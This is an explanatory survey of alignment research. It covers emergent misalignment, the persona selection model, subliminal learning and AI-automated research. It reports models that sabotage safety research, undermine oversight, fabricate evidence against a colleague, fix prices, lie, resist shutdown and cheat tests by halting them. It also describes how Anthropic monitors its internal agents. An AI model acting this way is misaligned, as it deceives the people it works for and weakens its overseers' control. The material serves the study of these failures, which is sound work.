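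Marks and colleagues report an experiment that tests a model's preference without asking for it. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was going to flip a coin to choose the model's task. Heads meant answering a simple question about dice, and tails meant writing a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

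The researchers then made 50 versions from five tasks that Claude liked and five that it disliked, swapping which task went with heads. Claude still favoured the result that led to the task it liked, while the version that had only been through pretraining was usually close to 50%. This suggests that later training gave the model a preference strong enough to affect text it wrote in somebody else's voice. But the model didn't have to give up anything to write "heads", so the experiment doesn't show what it would give up to avoid a task it disliked.

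### The argument from evolution

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain why they expect the values that matter to turn out alien, whatever today's models seem to prefer. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a part of the supplement, starts with squirrels, which hide nuts without planning for winter. Natural selection could have produced a squirrel that hid nuts because it wanted to pass on its genes. But that squirrel would have needed a brain that understood winter, food and mating, and an urge to hide nuts was much easier to evolve.

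People evolved to like sweet food in the same way, because sweetness used to be a good guide to nutrition. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the difference between tasty food and healthy food was small until people could make Oreos and Doritos. People have also invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Nothing in our ancestors' environment indicated that anyone would want such a thing.

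Yudkowsky and Soares think training works similarly, because it strengthens whatever produces behaviour that scores well at the time. Developers who want a model to help people may reward it when users press a thumbs-up button. The training data then fit both "do what is good for the user" and "do what makes the user press the button". They say today's models have learned something closer to the second, and that this is probably part of why some of them flatter users to the point of encouraging psychosis. They expect a superintelligence to inherit many such urges and find strange new ways to satisfy them. They think it would want something that seems pointless to us, and that human extinction would be a side effect.

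The CoinRun agent and the agent that collected useless keys show that training can produce this sort of fault. It is harder to show that training will miss its target by so much that nothing we value survives. Evolution is a single example, and it differs from training in some ways. *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, a post on LessWrong, argues that training is more like selective breeding. A dog breeder can notice that a friendly puppy also bites children and stop breeding from it, whereas natural selection does not aim at any particular kind of animal. But a breeder can only select for what he sees, and a superintelligence might behave differently once nobody could stop it.

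#### Whether human text helps

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that learning from human text makes a model more likely to care about human concepts, but in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier* they say this doesn't help much. They compare it to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, and correcting their typing errors. This improves the monkeys' chances enormously, but they would still almost certainly fail.

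This comparison assumes its conclusion. The monkeys' chances are hopeless because they type at random, but training doesn't pick values at random. Yudkowsky and Soares's more substantial reason is that caring about something in exactly the right way is a narrow target. That is plausible, but whether a near miss would be fatal depends on what the system is trying to do, and Carlsmith disagrees with them mainly on this point.

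They also deny that imitating people makes a model like a person. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they imagine an actress who learns to predict what each of the drunks in a bar will say. She doesn't get drunk herself. If she did, she would predict worse, because she would start to confuse one drunk with another.

The example is a good warning against taking a model's angry words as proof of anger. But drunkenness is an unusual trait because it makes the actress worse at her job, which kindness wouldn't. A kind novelist can write convincing murderers, so training for prediction gives no reason to remove kindness if it is there, and no particular reason to create it. Developers now also train the model to behave like one particular character in millions of conversations. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that this only gives the actress a longer run in the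 part. That matters if she has aims of her own for which she might abandon the part, and the example assumes she does.

### Carlsmith's reply

In an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith disputes the claims that AI motives will be alien and that alien motives would be fatal. Against the first claim, he points out that natural selection couldn't have made our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. A language model has concepts of honesty and helpfulness early in its training, so later training can use them. Flattery complicates his argument, since models can explain how it differs from helping, yet some still flatter. Having the right concepts helps training, but the rewards still have to favor acting on them.

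He also thinks people who worry about AI use the evidence unevenly. They count a chatbot's bizarre behavior against AI but learn nothing from all the conversations in which chatbots behave well. He notes that when models have deceived people or resisted shutdown in tests, they have mostly been trying to finish a task, to protect a goal such as being harmless, or perhaps to survive, and none of these goals is very strange. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to find out how their test was scored, seem to fit this pattern. Still, he finds it plausible that AI motives are stranger than they look, and some models' private reasoning gives him a creepy sense of an alien mind.

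Carlsmith mainly argues that strange motives needn't be unsafe. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a system that reshapes the whole future to suit its favourite outcome. Carlsmith accepts that this would be disastrous unless the system's values were exactly right, but he thinks developers should instead build systems that follow instructions and refuse certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Such a system would refuse these actions in the way an honest person refuses to tell a lie now, even if refusing means she will tell five later.

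A rule of this sort can be slightly wrong and still work. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout its training but differs from it in some unusual cases. If schmonesty also rules out the lies that would help the AI take power, the AI is safe in those situations. He compares this to programs that recognise cats. They make mistakes no person would make, so their idea of a cat is in some sense alien, but they still recognise most new pictures of cats. Classifying a picture needs a less accurate concept than producing the most cat-like picture possible, and he thinks refusing bad actions is more like classifying.

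A capable agent may make the task harder, though. A photograph doesn't try to fool a cat recogniser, but an AI told to earn as much money as possible will search through many plans, including unusual ones, and might find one that honesty forbids and schmonesty allows. Carlsmith discusses a related problem, in which an AI that won't lie finds a way to take power without lying. This could happen even if its idea of honesty were perfectly human. His answer is partly to limit what the AI can do, so that it has few routes to power and some chance of failing on each. Its wish for more power might then not outweigh its reluctance and the risk of failure.

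He shows that the argument from alien motives to extinction is incomplete, but he neither shows nor claims that developers can make AIs with such motives behave well. He agrees that strange motives are harder to predict, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on a smarter-than-human AI with such motives to turn down power. He is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which could help people work out how to make later ones safe.

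### The assistant as a character

Marks and colleagues offer a reason why an assistant's motives might not be strange. In their persona selection model, a language model learns during pretraining to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and robots from films. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Claude's behaviour when talking to a user depends mostly on this character's traits.

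They think this explains some odd habits. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers had no reason to reward either remark, but both would be normal from a human character.

An experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023) suggests that what a language model knows affects its behavior more directly than a person's knowledge does. They trained a model on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without any examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German. Similarly, if a model learns that the character it plays is honest, that knowledge may itself affect how it plays the character, whereas a person wouldn't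 become honest by reading that honest people return lost wallets.

Descriptions of badly behaved AIs can have the same effect. Researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with a goal of making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of its training rewarded this. More likely, its training text had described imaginary AIs that take over the world to make paperclips, and the model wrote what an AI with a secret goal would be expected to say. They also report that when Tice and colleagues (2026) added descriptions of well-behaved AIs to a model's pretraining text, the finished assistant behaved better, and that descriptions of malicious AIs made it behave worse. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend writing more stories about admirable AIs.

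The theory also covers emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad task makes it behave badly in general. It treats each training example as evidence about what sort of character would respond that way. It predicts familiar dangers, such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. In a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with its competitors to fix prices and lied in negotiations. Many businesspeople have done the same, so a model with human-like values may not have good ones.

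#### Who is choosing

If the theory is right, the question of whether a model holds a value may be ambiguous. The Assistant could value honesty, in the sense that the character tells the truth even when this harms it, while the system that produces the character has quite different values or none. Armstrong's imaginary combination of a gunman and a victim raised the same difficulty about whose goal a system has.

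Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities for where an AI system's goals lie, and are unsure which is correct. On one view, the language model is like an operating system running a simulation, and the Assistant is a person inside it, so all the goals belong to the Assistant. On the opposite view, the model is like a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask. It has its own goals and might one day stop acting as the Assistant. An intermediate possibility is that training produces a simple mechanism for switching between characters. For example, if developers rewarded a system for keeping users talking, it could learn to switch characters whenever a user seemed bored. The system as a whole would then work to hold users' attention, even if none of its characters had that goal.

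Trained models mostly just continue text that isn't formatted as a conversation, which is some evidence against the monster, a hidden agent with its own plans. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual formatting, it treated the request as a fragment of a computer file and completed the file. A hidden agent would have no obvious reason to do that, though it might have no reason to do anything else either. The coin experiment is evidence for such an agent, because the Assistant's preferences affected a message that the Assistant wasn't writing.

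The strongest reason to doubt that the theory will stay useful is that systems can develop goals without human characters to copy. Programs have learned chess and Go from random starting points by reinforcement learning alone, and language models now go through much more reinforcement learning than before. Marks and colleagues say the theory didn't seem to become less useful in 2025, when this training grew substantially, but they present this as an impression, not a measurement.

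### What each view predicts

The three views agree about much of what people see today, since all are consistent with a polite assistant that sometimes behaves oddly. They differ more about what would happen if such a system became far more capable and had a real chance to take power.

| View | What the system would do | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Take power to pursue something people find pointless | Systems that go on refusing power as their abilities and opportunities grow |
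| Carlsmith | Possibly refuse, even with strange motives, though people would find it harder to predict than a human | Small oddities in a system's motives regularly leading it to seize power |
| Marks and colleagues | Whatever its character would do, which might be to refuse out of decency or accept out of ambition | Lasting goals that fit no character in its training text |

Researchers could test some of this before any system is that powerful. Marks and colleagues suggest that models might become less like characters if developers trained them on work with no human counterpart, such as interpreting data from industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories directly. If a model trained this way still had recognisably human motives, their theory would pass a hard test. If it developed stable aims that nobody could describe in ordinary language, Yudkowsky and Soares would have much better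 evidence for their view than the squirrel example.

Carlsmith proposes training models to follow instructions in some situations and testing them in others, to learn how far good behaviour carries over. Yudkowsky and Soares can object that no safe test reproduces the moment when an AI could win. Carlsmith's answer depends on researchers first making sure that a model isn't behaving well just to mislead them, because a model that knew it was being tested could pass every time.

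## How a narrow fault in training can change a model's morals, 2025 to 2026

If an assistant's motives depend on which character its training selects, a small fault in that training could select a different one. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an experiment in which this seems to have happened. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a Python program and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The examples had nothing to do with violence, politics or ethics.

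The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, how to make money quickly, or what to do when bored. Some answers encouraged users to injure themselves, recommended violence or favoured wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values and for coherence. A coherent answer that scored below 30 for values counted as misaligned. On the eight main questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o almost never did. In the version that *Nature* published in January 2026, the rate reached 50% in the worst case. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

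The reversed sign that made GPT-2 obscene affected the score of everything the model wrote. In this experiment the fault was confined to code, yet the model's answers changed on subjects the training did not cover.

### The same code for a class

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user explained he needed insecure code for a computer security class. This change largely eliminated the effect.

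The code was the same in both versions, so insecure code alone can't explain the change in the model's morals. The versions differ in what they imply about the code's author, because supplying insecure code to a teacher is helpful, while slipping it into a stranger's program is a betrayal.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this evidence could be. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the assistant is an honest helper rather than a saboteur. An honest helper leaves an undisclosed security hole in 1% of programs, and a saboteur does so in 80%. Each flawed program multiplies the odds in favour of the saboteur by 80. After two such programs, the odds are 6.4 to 1 that the assistant is a saboteur, and after three they are 512 to 1. But if a teacher has asked for insecure code, an honest helper is as likely to supply it as a saboteur, so the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 in favour of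 the honest helper after any number of examples.

Without calculating odds like this, training makes the example answers more probable, and one way to do that is to make the model more like a saboteur. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, a forum post, argues that the spread looks more like inference than damage to the model. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests that developers ask what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person might behave in other situations. This is close to the persona selection model.

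The control shows that the harm a faulty training example does depends on its context. A programmer could find every security hole in the 6,000 answers and still not predict that the model would start praising violence. A company that trained on flawed code by accident would also have no reason to present it as material for a class.

### Wrong advice about cars

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) showed that the effect isn't limited to code. The researchers had GPT-4o write good and bad answers to questions in eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Some of the bad answers were absurdly wrong and others were subtly wrong. Training on the bad answers in any field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on the good ones did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a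 model trained on wrong advice about cars listed bank robbery first. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the absurd ones, which is worrying because they are also harder for a reviewer to spot.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and the effect was about as strong. So the bad examples did more than undo safety training.

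Wang and colleagues also produced general misalignment through reinforcement learning. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for insecure code or for wrong answers in other fields. Because a reward is only a number, it carries much less information than thousands of written examples. They infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. In its written reasoning, the original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT. The models rewarded for wrong answers sometimes referred to another role, such as a "bad boy persona".

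A training set doesn't have to be entirely bad to cause some misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers, 25% bad answers were enough for health advice, and 75% for code.

### A pattern for villains

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of program that other researchers had used to find features for sarcasm and secrecy. They built it from the model's activity on pretraining text, because they guessed that the important concepts had formed before anyone trained the model as an assistant. It gave them 2.1 million features, which they narrowed down in stages:

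1. They ran the model on their test questions before and after the bad training, and picked out 1,000 features whose activity had risen a lot.
2. They strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o and looked for the ones that made it misaligned while it still wrote coherently. This left ten.
3. They weakened those ten in the misaligned models, which reduced the bad behaviour.
4. They looked at which passages of ordinary text made each of the ten most active.

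The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. OpenAI's examples include German servicemen laughing about attacks on civilians, a schemer in fan fiction and a man boasting about a method for seducing women. Several of the other nine features involve sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

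Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned some wicked characters during pretraining. Training it to give bad advice about cars strengthens such a character, because doing so makes that advice more likely. The model then also takes on the character's other habits, which have nothing to do with cars.

Experiments that strengthened and weakened the toxic persona feature support this, since they show that it affects behaviour and doesn't merely accompany it. But this feature alone can't account for everything. Strengthening it made the model recommend more crimes without making it wrong about facts more often. Models trained on insecure code tended to mention a desire for control or to violate people's privacy, while those trained on bad advice tended to give harmful advice. No single feature produced quite the same mixture of faults as any of the misaligned models.

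The feature also gave early warning. Its activity rose clearly when only 5% of the training answers were bad and the model still scored zero for misalignment, so developers who checked only the model's answers would have missed the problem.

### How easily the change reverses

After training GPT-4o on 6,000 insecure programs, Wang and colleagues trained it further on secure ones. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. Training it on correct health advice instead reduced misalignment to 0.5%, but left the model more likely to keep writing insecure code than retraining on secure code did. In a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours didn't fully return to their original level.

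Such a quick recovery suggests that the bad training had only made another character more prominent, without destroying the helpful one. But the speed may sometimes be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and it didn't return during the second round of risky advice. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again.

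This means that a model can appear to recover its morals when it has partly learned something else, such as writing at greater length. It doesn't refute OpenAI's result, which came from a different model and different data. Domingues and colleagues also mention a 2026 finding by Dubiński, Betley and others that some remedies leave a model that passes the standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt contains certain cues.

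### When training rewards cheating

In all these experiments, researchers deliberately chose bad examples or rewarded bad answers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that similar damage could follow when models learn to cheat on programming tasks, a fault that occurs without anyone intending it. A program scores each answer by running tests on it, and a model can sometimes pass without solving the problem, for example by making the tests stop before they check anything.

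The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how Anthropic gave a pretrained model hints about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, as expected. According to Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, Anthropic's models also cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to undermine human oversight. Some sabotaged AI safety research, although the training had rewarded none of these other behaviors.

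The most reliable remedy Anthropic found was to change the instructions during training. When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this case, the model still cheated, but it behaved much better in other ways. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. As in the control with the security class, the model does the same thing in both conditions, but the instructions change what that behavior implies. With permission, the model is following instructions when it cheats, rather than defying a strict warning. This difference would also explain the result in The Decoder's title, that forbidding the cheating more strictly made sabotage and lying more likely.

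#### Attempts to repeat it

Outside researchers couldn't examine Anthropic's models or training methods, so they tried to reproduce the result with open ones. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute used four models from two families, Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. They described the tricks and told the models not to use them, but all four still learned to cheat under most settings. The wider misconduct was much less consistent. On a combined score for that misconduct, the worst models in this group reached 4% to 6.4%. In other versions of the experiment, one Olmo model reached 14.8%, while the largest GPT-OSS model became better behaved.

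The averages don't reflect how much results differed between tests. In one test, the model works for a trading firm and can gain influence by inventing evidence against a human colleague. The Olmo model that scored 14.8% overall invented evidence 71% of the time in this test, but gave misaligned answers to only 4.4% of the original questions from Betley's study.

Jose and Stastny got a clearer result with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that cheating was the way to pass. They scored overall misconduct from 0 to 1, and the five models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that cheated with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. But Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from giving permission, so whether it helps may depend on the model or the exact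 wording.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) suggests another limit. Two small Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time while their training instructions contained an extra sentence about passing the test. When the researchers removed that sentence, the cheating almost disappeared, as intended. But the models could still cheat, and a user who happened to write something similar might trigger the cheating again.

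Training a model to cheat had milder effects at OpenAI, where Wang and colleagues used real programming problems. The model scored zero on their main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, and its toxic persona feature was more active. A test for open malice may therefore miss the misconduct that cheating encourages.

#### Teaching a model that cheating is fine

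Jose and Stastny also asked whether developers could protect a model before the faulty training began. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating on tests as useful because it helps developers find weaknesses. One was a history of AI safety that began with OpenAI's boat going round in circles.

The model seemed to learn the lesson, since it described cheating favourably, applied the idea to related questions and kept to it through several turns of counterargument. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models that had never seen the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, all worse than any of the other five. If the documents had made no difference, the nine runs would have divided this way by chance once in 126 times.

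Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to break the model's existing link between cheating and bad character. In a separate test, other documents only had to add a new link, between cheating and particular ethical positions, and models that learned to cheat did adopt those positions. The failure makes it harder to judge a model's morals by discussing them with it, because the model could state and defend a belief that cheating was harmless without that belief controlling what it learned from cheating.

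### Whether a villain is the right explanation

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the bad training switches a model to an evil character. They suggest that a person who had turned evil would be evil about everything. They recorded the original model's internal numbers for the training requests and for hundreds of test questions, and measured how far each question was from the average training request. After the bad training, the closer a question was, the more evil the answers tended to be. The correlation between distance and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that the pattern had no exceptions.

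The researchers also changed the form of the training examples but kept their content, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code. This reduced the misalignment by 52.5% on average. If the model had picked up a character only from the content of the advice, the change in form should not have mattered.

A misaligned model's internal activity differs from a normal model's along a particular direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had found similar directions in separately trained models but had not settled whether the models used the same components. Li and colleagues found close agreement between models trained on medical and on financial advice, but almost none between those and a model trained on insecure code. Removing a medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing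 the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised them to 15.3%.

These results count against the idea of a single evil switch that works the same way in every model. They are weaker evidence against the broader idea that training strengthens human-like characters, because a character can be more prominent in some situations than in others. Li and colleagues also compared their trained models with models they had simply told to be evil. On average, distance made no difference in the models told to be evil, but results varied widely among the four models tested. In one of them, Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 with the training, so it did not distinguish the two.

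Domingues and colleagues give reason to doubt how general the original finding is. They trained eight open models on 13 sets of bad examples and measured eight kinds of behaviour, from deception and flattery to discrimination and hostility to humans. For each behaviour, they divided the increase by the largest increase possible:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is how often the model behaved badly before the training and r′ is how often it did afterwards. If a model deceived people 20% of the time before and 60% afterwards, Δ would be 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The researchers excluded test questions about the subject of the training. They also tested the models' general ability in knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

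| Model | Average Δ | Change in ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

When Domingues and colleagues trained the models on good answers to the same requests, behaviour hardly changed, so the bad answers were responsible. Training on insecure code, which had started this line of research, produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, although it increased discrimination by 0.18 on the researchers' scale. The two newest models changed least. For one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, this may be because the training method altered only part of its unusual design, so the result doesn't establish that newer models are more resistant. The researchers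 trained each model only once on each set, so they can't say how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

### A human kind of wickedness

These experiments support the concern about bugs in an AI's first programming. A fault confined to car maintenance or programming tests changed how models treated people in unrelated situations. The effect varies widely, and some models barely show it, but a developer can't safely assume that a fault in one area of training will affect only that area.

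These results also bear on the orthogonality thesis. Six of the eight models in the table lost less than two percentage points of ability, and most of those six behaved noticeably worse. Developers can therefore make today's models behave worse while leaving their ability nearly intact. Understanding didn't prevent the bad behaviour, since the version of o3-mini that referred to a "bad boy persona" could name what was wrong with its role but still played it, much like Bensinger's genie. Deutsch's followers can answer that a language model isn't a mind and so could never have criticised its role.

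The models' bad behaviour was all recognisably human. They boasted, lied, flattered, retaliated against rules and schemed for influence, as characters in human writing do, and OpenAI traced much of this to a feature in the model that responds to human villains. Pretraining on human text evidently makes some bad outcomes much more likely than others. If all the goals in Bostrom's space of possible minds were equally likely, training on faulty web server code should be no more likely to produce a villain than a mind that wants to count grains of sand.

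The tests may make this pattern look tidier than it is. Wang and colleagues counted satirical or absurd answers as incoherent and replaced them with newly sampled ones. A model with truly strange morals might therefore have had its oddest answers discarded, while a model that gave stereotypically villainous answers would have scored highly. To find out whether bad training ever produces alien morals, researchers would have to read the answers that the graders reject.

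A model that acts like a familiar villain isn't safe either, though people know a good deal about how villains behave and can look for the signs. It is less clear that people could reason with such a model. The successful reversals all came from more training, which changes a model's parameters whether or not anyone has given it a good argument. Jose and Stastny's model, which could argue capably in a debate about cheating, suggests that changing what a model says it believes may not improve its later conduct.

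## What passes from one AI system to the next, 2025 to 2026

A faulty model that helps build later models may pass its fault on to them. Armstrong's argument about agents that people build indirectly left open whether a goal would survive many rounds of improvement, and in 2013 nobody could observe such a process. By late 2026, AI systems were writing code and running experiments for their successors, a limited version of that process in which people stayed in charge.

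### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of Claude's role in its AI research and development, based on internal records, including Slack messages. It used a scale from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading" the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did not reach AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

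At AL4 a person still gives the instruction and may also decide whether to use the result, so Claude did not necessarily choose a quarter of the next Claude's design.

OpenAI describes a similar arrangement in *Research acceleration* (2026), which announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day its human researchers did. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the agents' output. That could understate their influence, since a decision about what to try next may take only a sentence, but OpenAI says people still set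 its research priorities.

Both companies were measuring themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases. Anthropic also had a reason to impress investors, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

METR published an outside check on 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied Anthropic's data for about 11 weeks and interviewed Anthropic staff. It estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. ETV Bharat's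 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's view that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic about how to read the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold the company had set as an early warning. Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge who is right.

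People see very little of this work directly. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were active at a time on Anthropic's main internal platform. A monitoring program checked each action and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in August. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a person. If an agent put a fault into the next model, the first check on it would usually be automated.

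### A love of owls in lists of numbers

A model can also affect a later one by writing its training data. Developers often train one model, the student, on examples written by another, the teacher. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues asked whether a trait could pass to the student through examples unrelated to that trait.

Researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A filter kept only answers made up of whole numbers from 0 to 999 in the right format, so no answer could mention an owl. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these answers and asked it for its favourite animal. It chose the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Training on numbers from a copy that hadn't been told it loved owls had no such effect.

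Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. Betley and colleagues had discovered that training a model on insecure code can make it broadly misaligned, and Cloud and colleagues used such a model as the teacher. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output, but students trained on the remaining lists still sometimes recommended crime or violence.

The numbers don't seem to contain a hidden message. When the researchers put the lists in a model's prompt instead of training it on them, it didn't pick up the trait. Traits also didn't usually pass between unrelated models. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not make Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, favor owls. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other, apparently because OpenAI had started training both from the same parameters.

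A toy example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a teacher model and a student model each have only two parameters, p and q, which start at 0. A model's liking for owls equals p, and its tendency to write the digit 7 equals p + 2q. Raising the teacher's p to 0.5 makes it like owls and also raises its tendency to write sevens to 0.5. The student is then trained only to match that tendency to write sevens. The usual training method changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the output, so q moves twice as far as p. The student ends up with p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, which matches the teacher's tendency because 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Since its p is now 0.1, the student has also acquired a fifth of the teacher's liking for owls.

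Raising p might make sevens rarer in a student that started from different parameters, so that its tendency to write them was −p + 2q. Training would then set p to −0.1 and q to 0.2. This student would write just as many sevens but like owls less than before.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose a teacher and student start with the same parameters, and one small step of training moves the teacher's parameters in a direction d. The student then takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's output, on any subject. If J is a table of how much each parameter affects each output, the student moves in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's is |Jd|², which can't be negative because it is a square. The student therefore won't move away from the teacher's trait, though it may not move towards it either. Real training takes many steps,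 so the theorem helps to explain the experiments but doesn't guarantee that a trait will pass on or predict how strongly.

These results mean developers can't rely on reading a faulty model's output and removing the bad parts before they train another model on it. They can reduce the risk by choosing a teacher that started from different parameters. A successor trained from new random parameters would also be protected from this particular effect, even if its predecessor had written much of its data. The risk is greater when a company makes several models from the same pretrained model.

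The persona selection model doesn't easily explain the owl result. If the student had inferred what sort of character would write such numbers, an unrelated model should have been able to infer it too.

### AI researchers that repair faults

AI systems can also reduce faults in other models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of fault, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and power-seeking. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on a small open model. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one chip and shared the results.

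For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

improvement = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

The overall score was the geometric mean of the test results, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. A method that scored 0.8, 0.8 and 0 would have an ordinary average of 0.53 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing the fault on some tests and ignoring it on others.

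For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for wider testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several tests seems to have mattered, because improvements didn't carry over when agents worked on only one.

The agents also did better than people on the seven faults for which Chen and colleagues collected human ideas, overtaking the best idea from 28 experienced safety researchers after an average of 6.4 hours. But each person had at most eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing the results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. The comparison shows that agents can try many more ideas than people can, but it doesn't show that their individual ideas are better.

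In this experiment, the agents couldn't pass on their own traits the way the owl-loving teacher model did. The rules banned training data copied from the agents or from any stronger model, and 74% of the methods used text that the faulty model had written.

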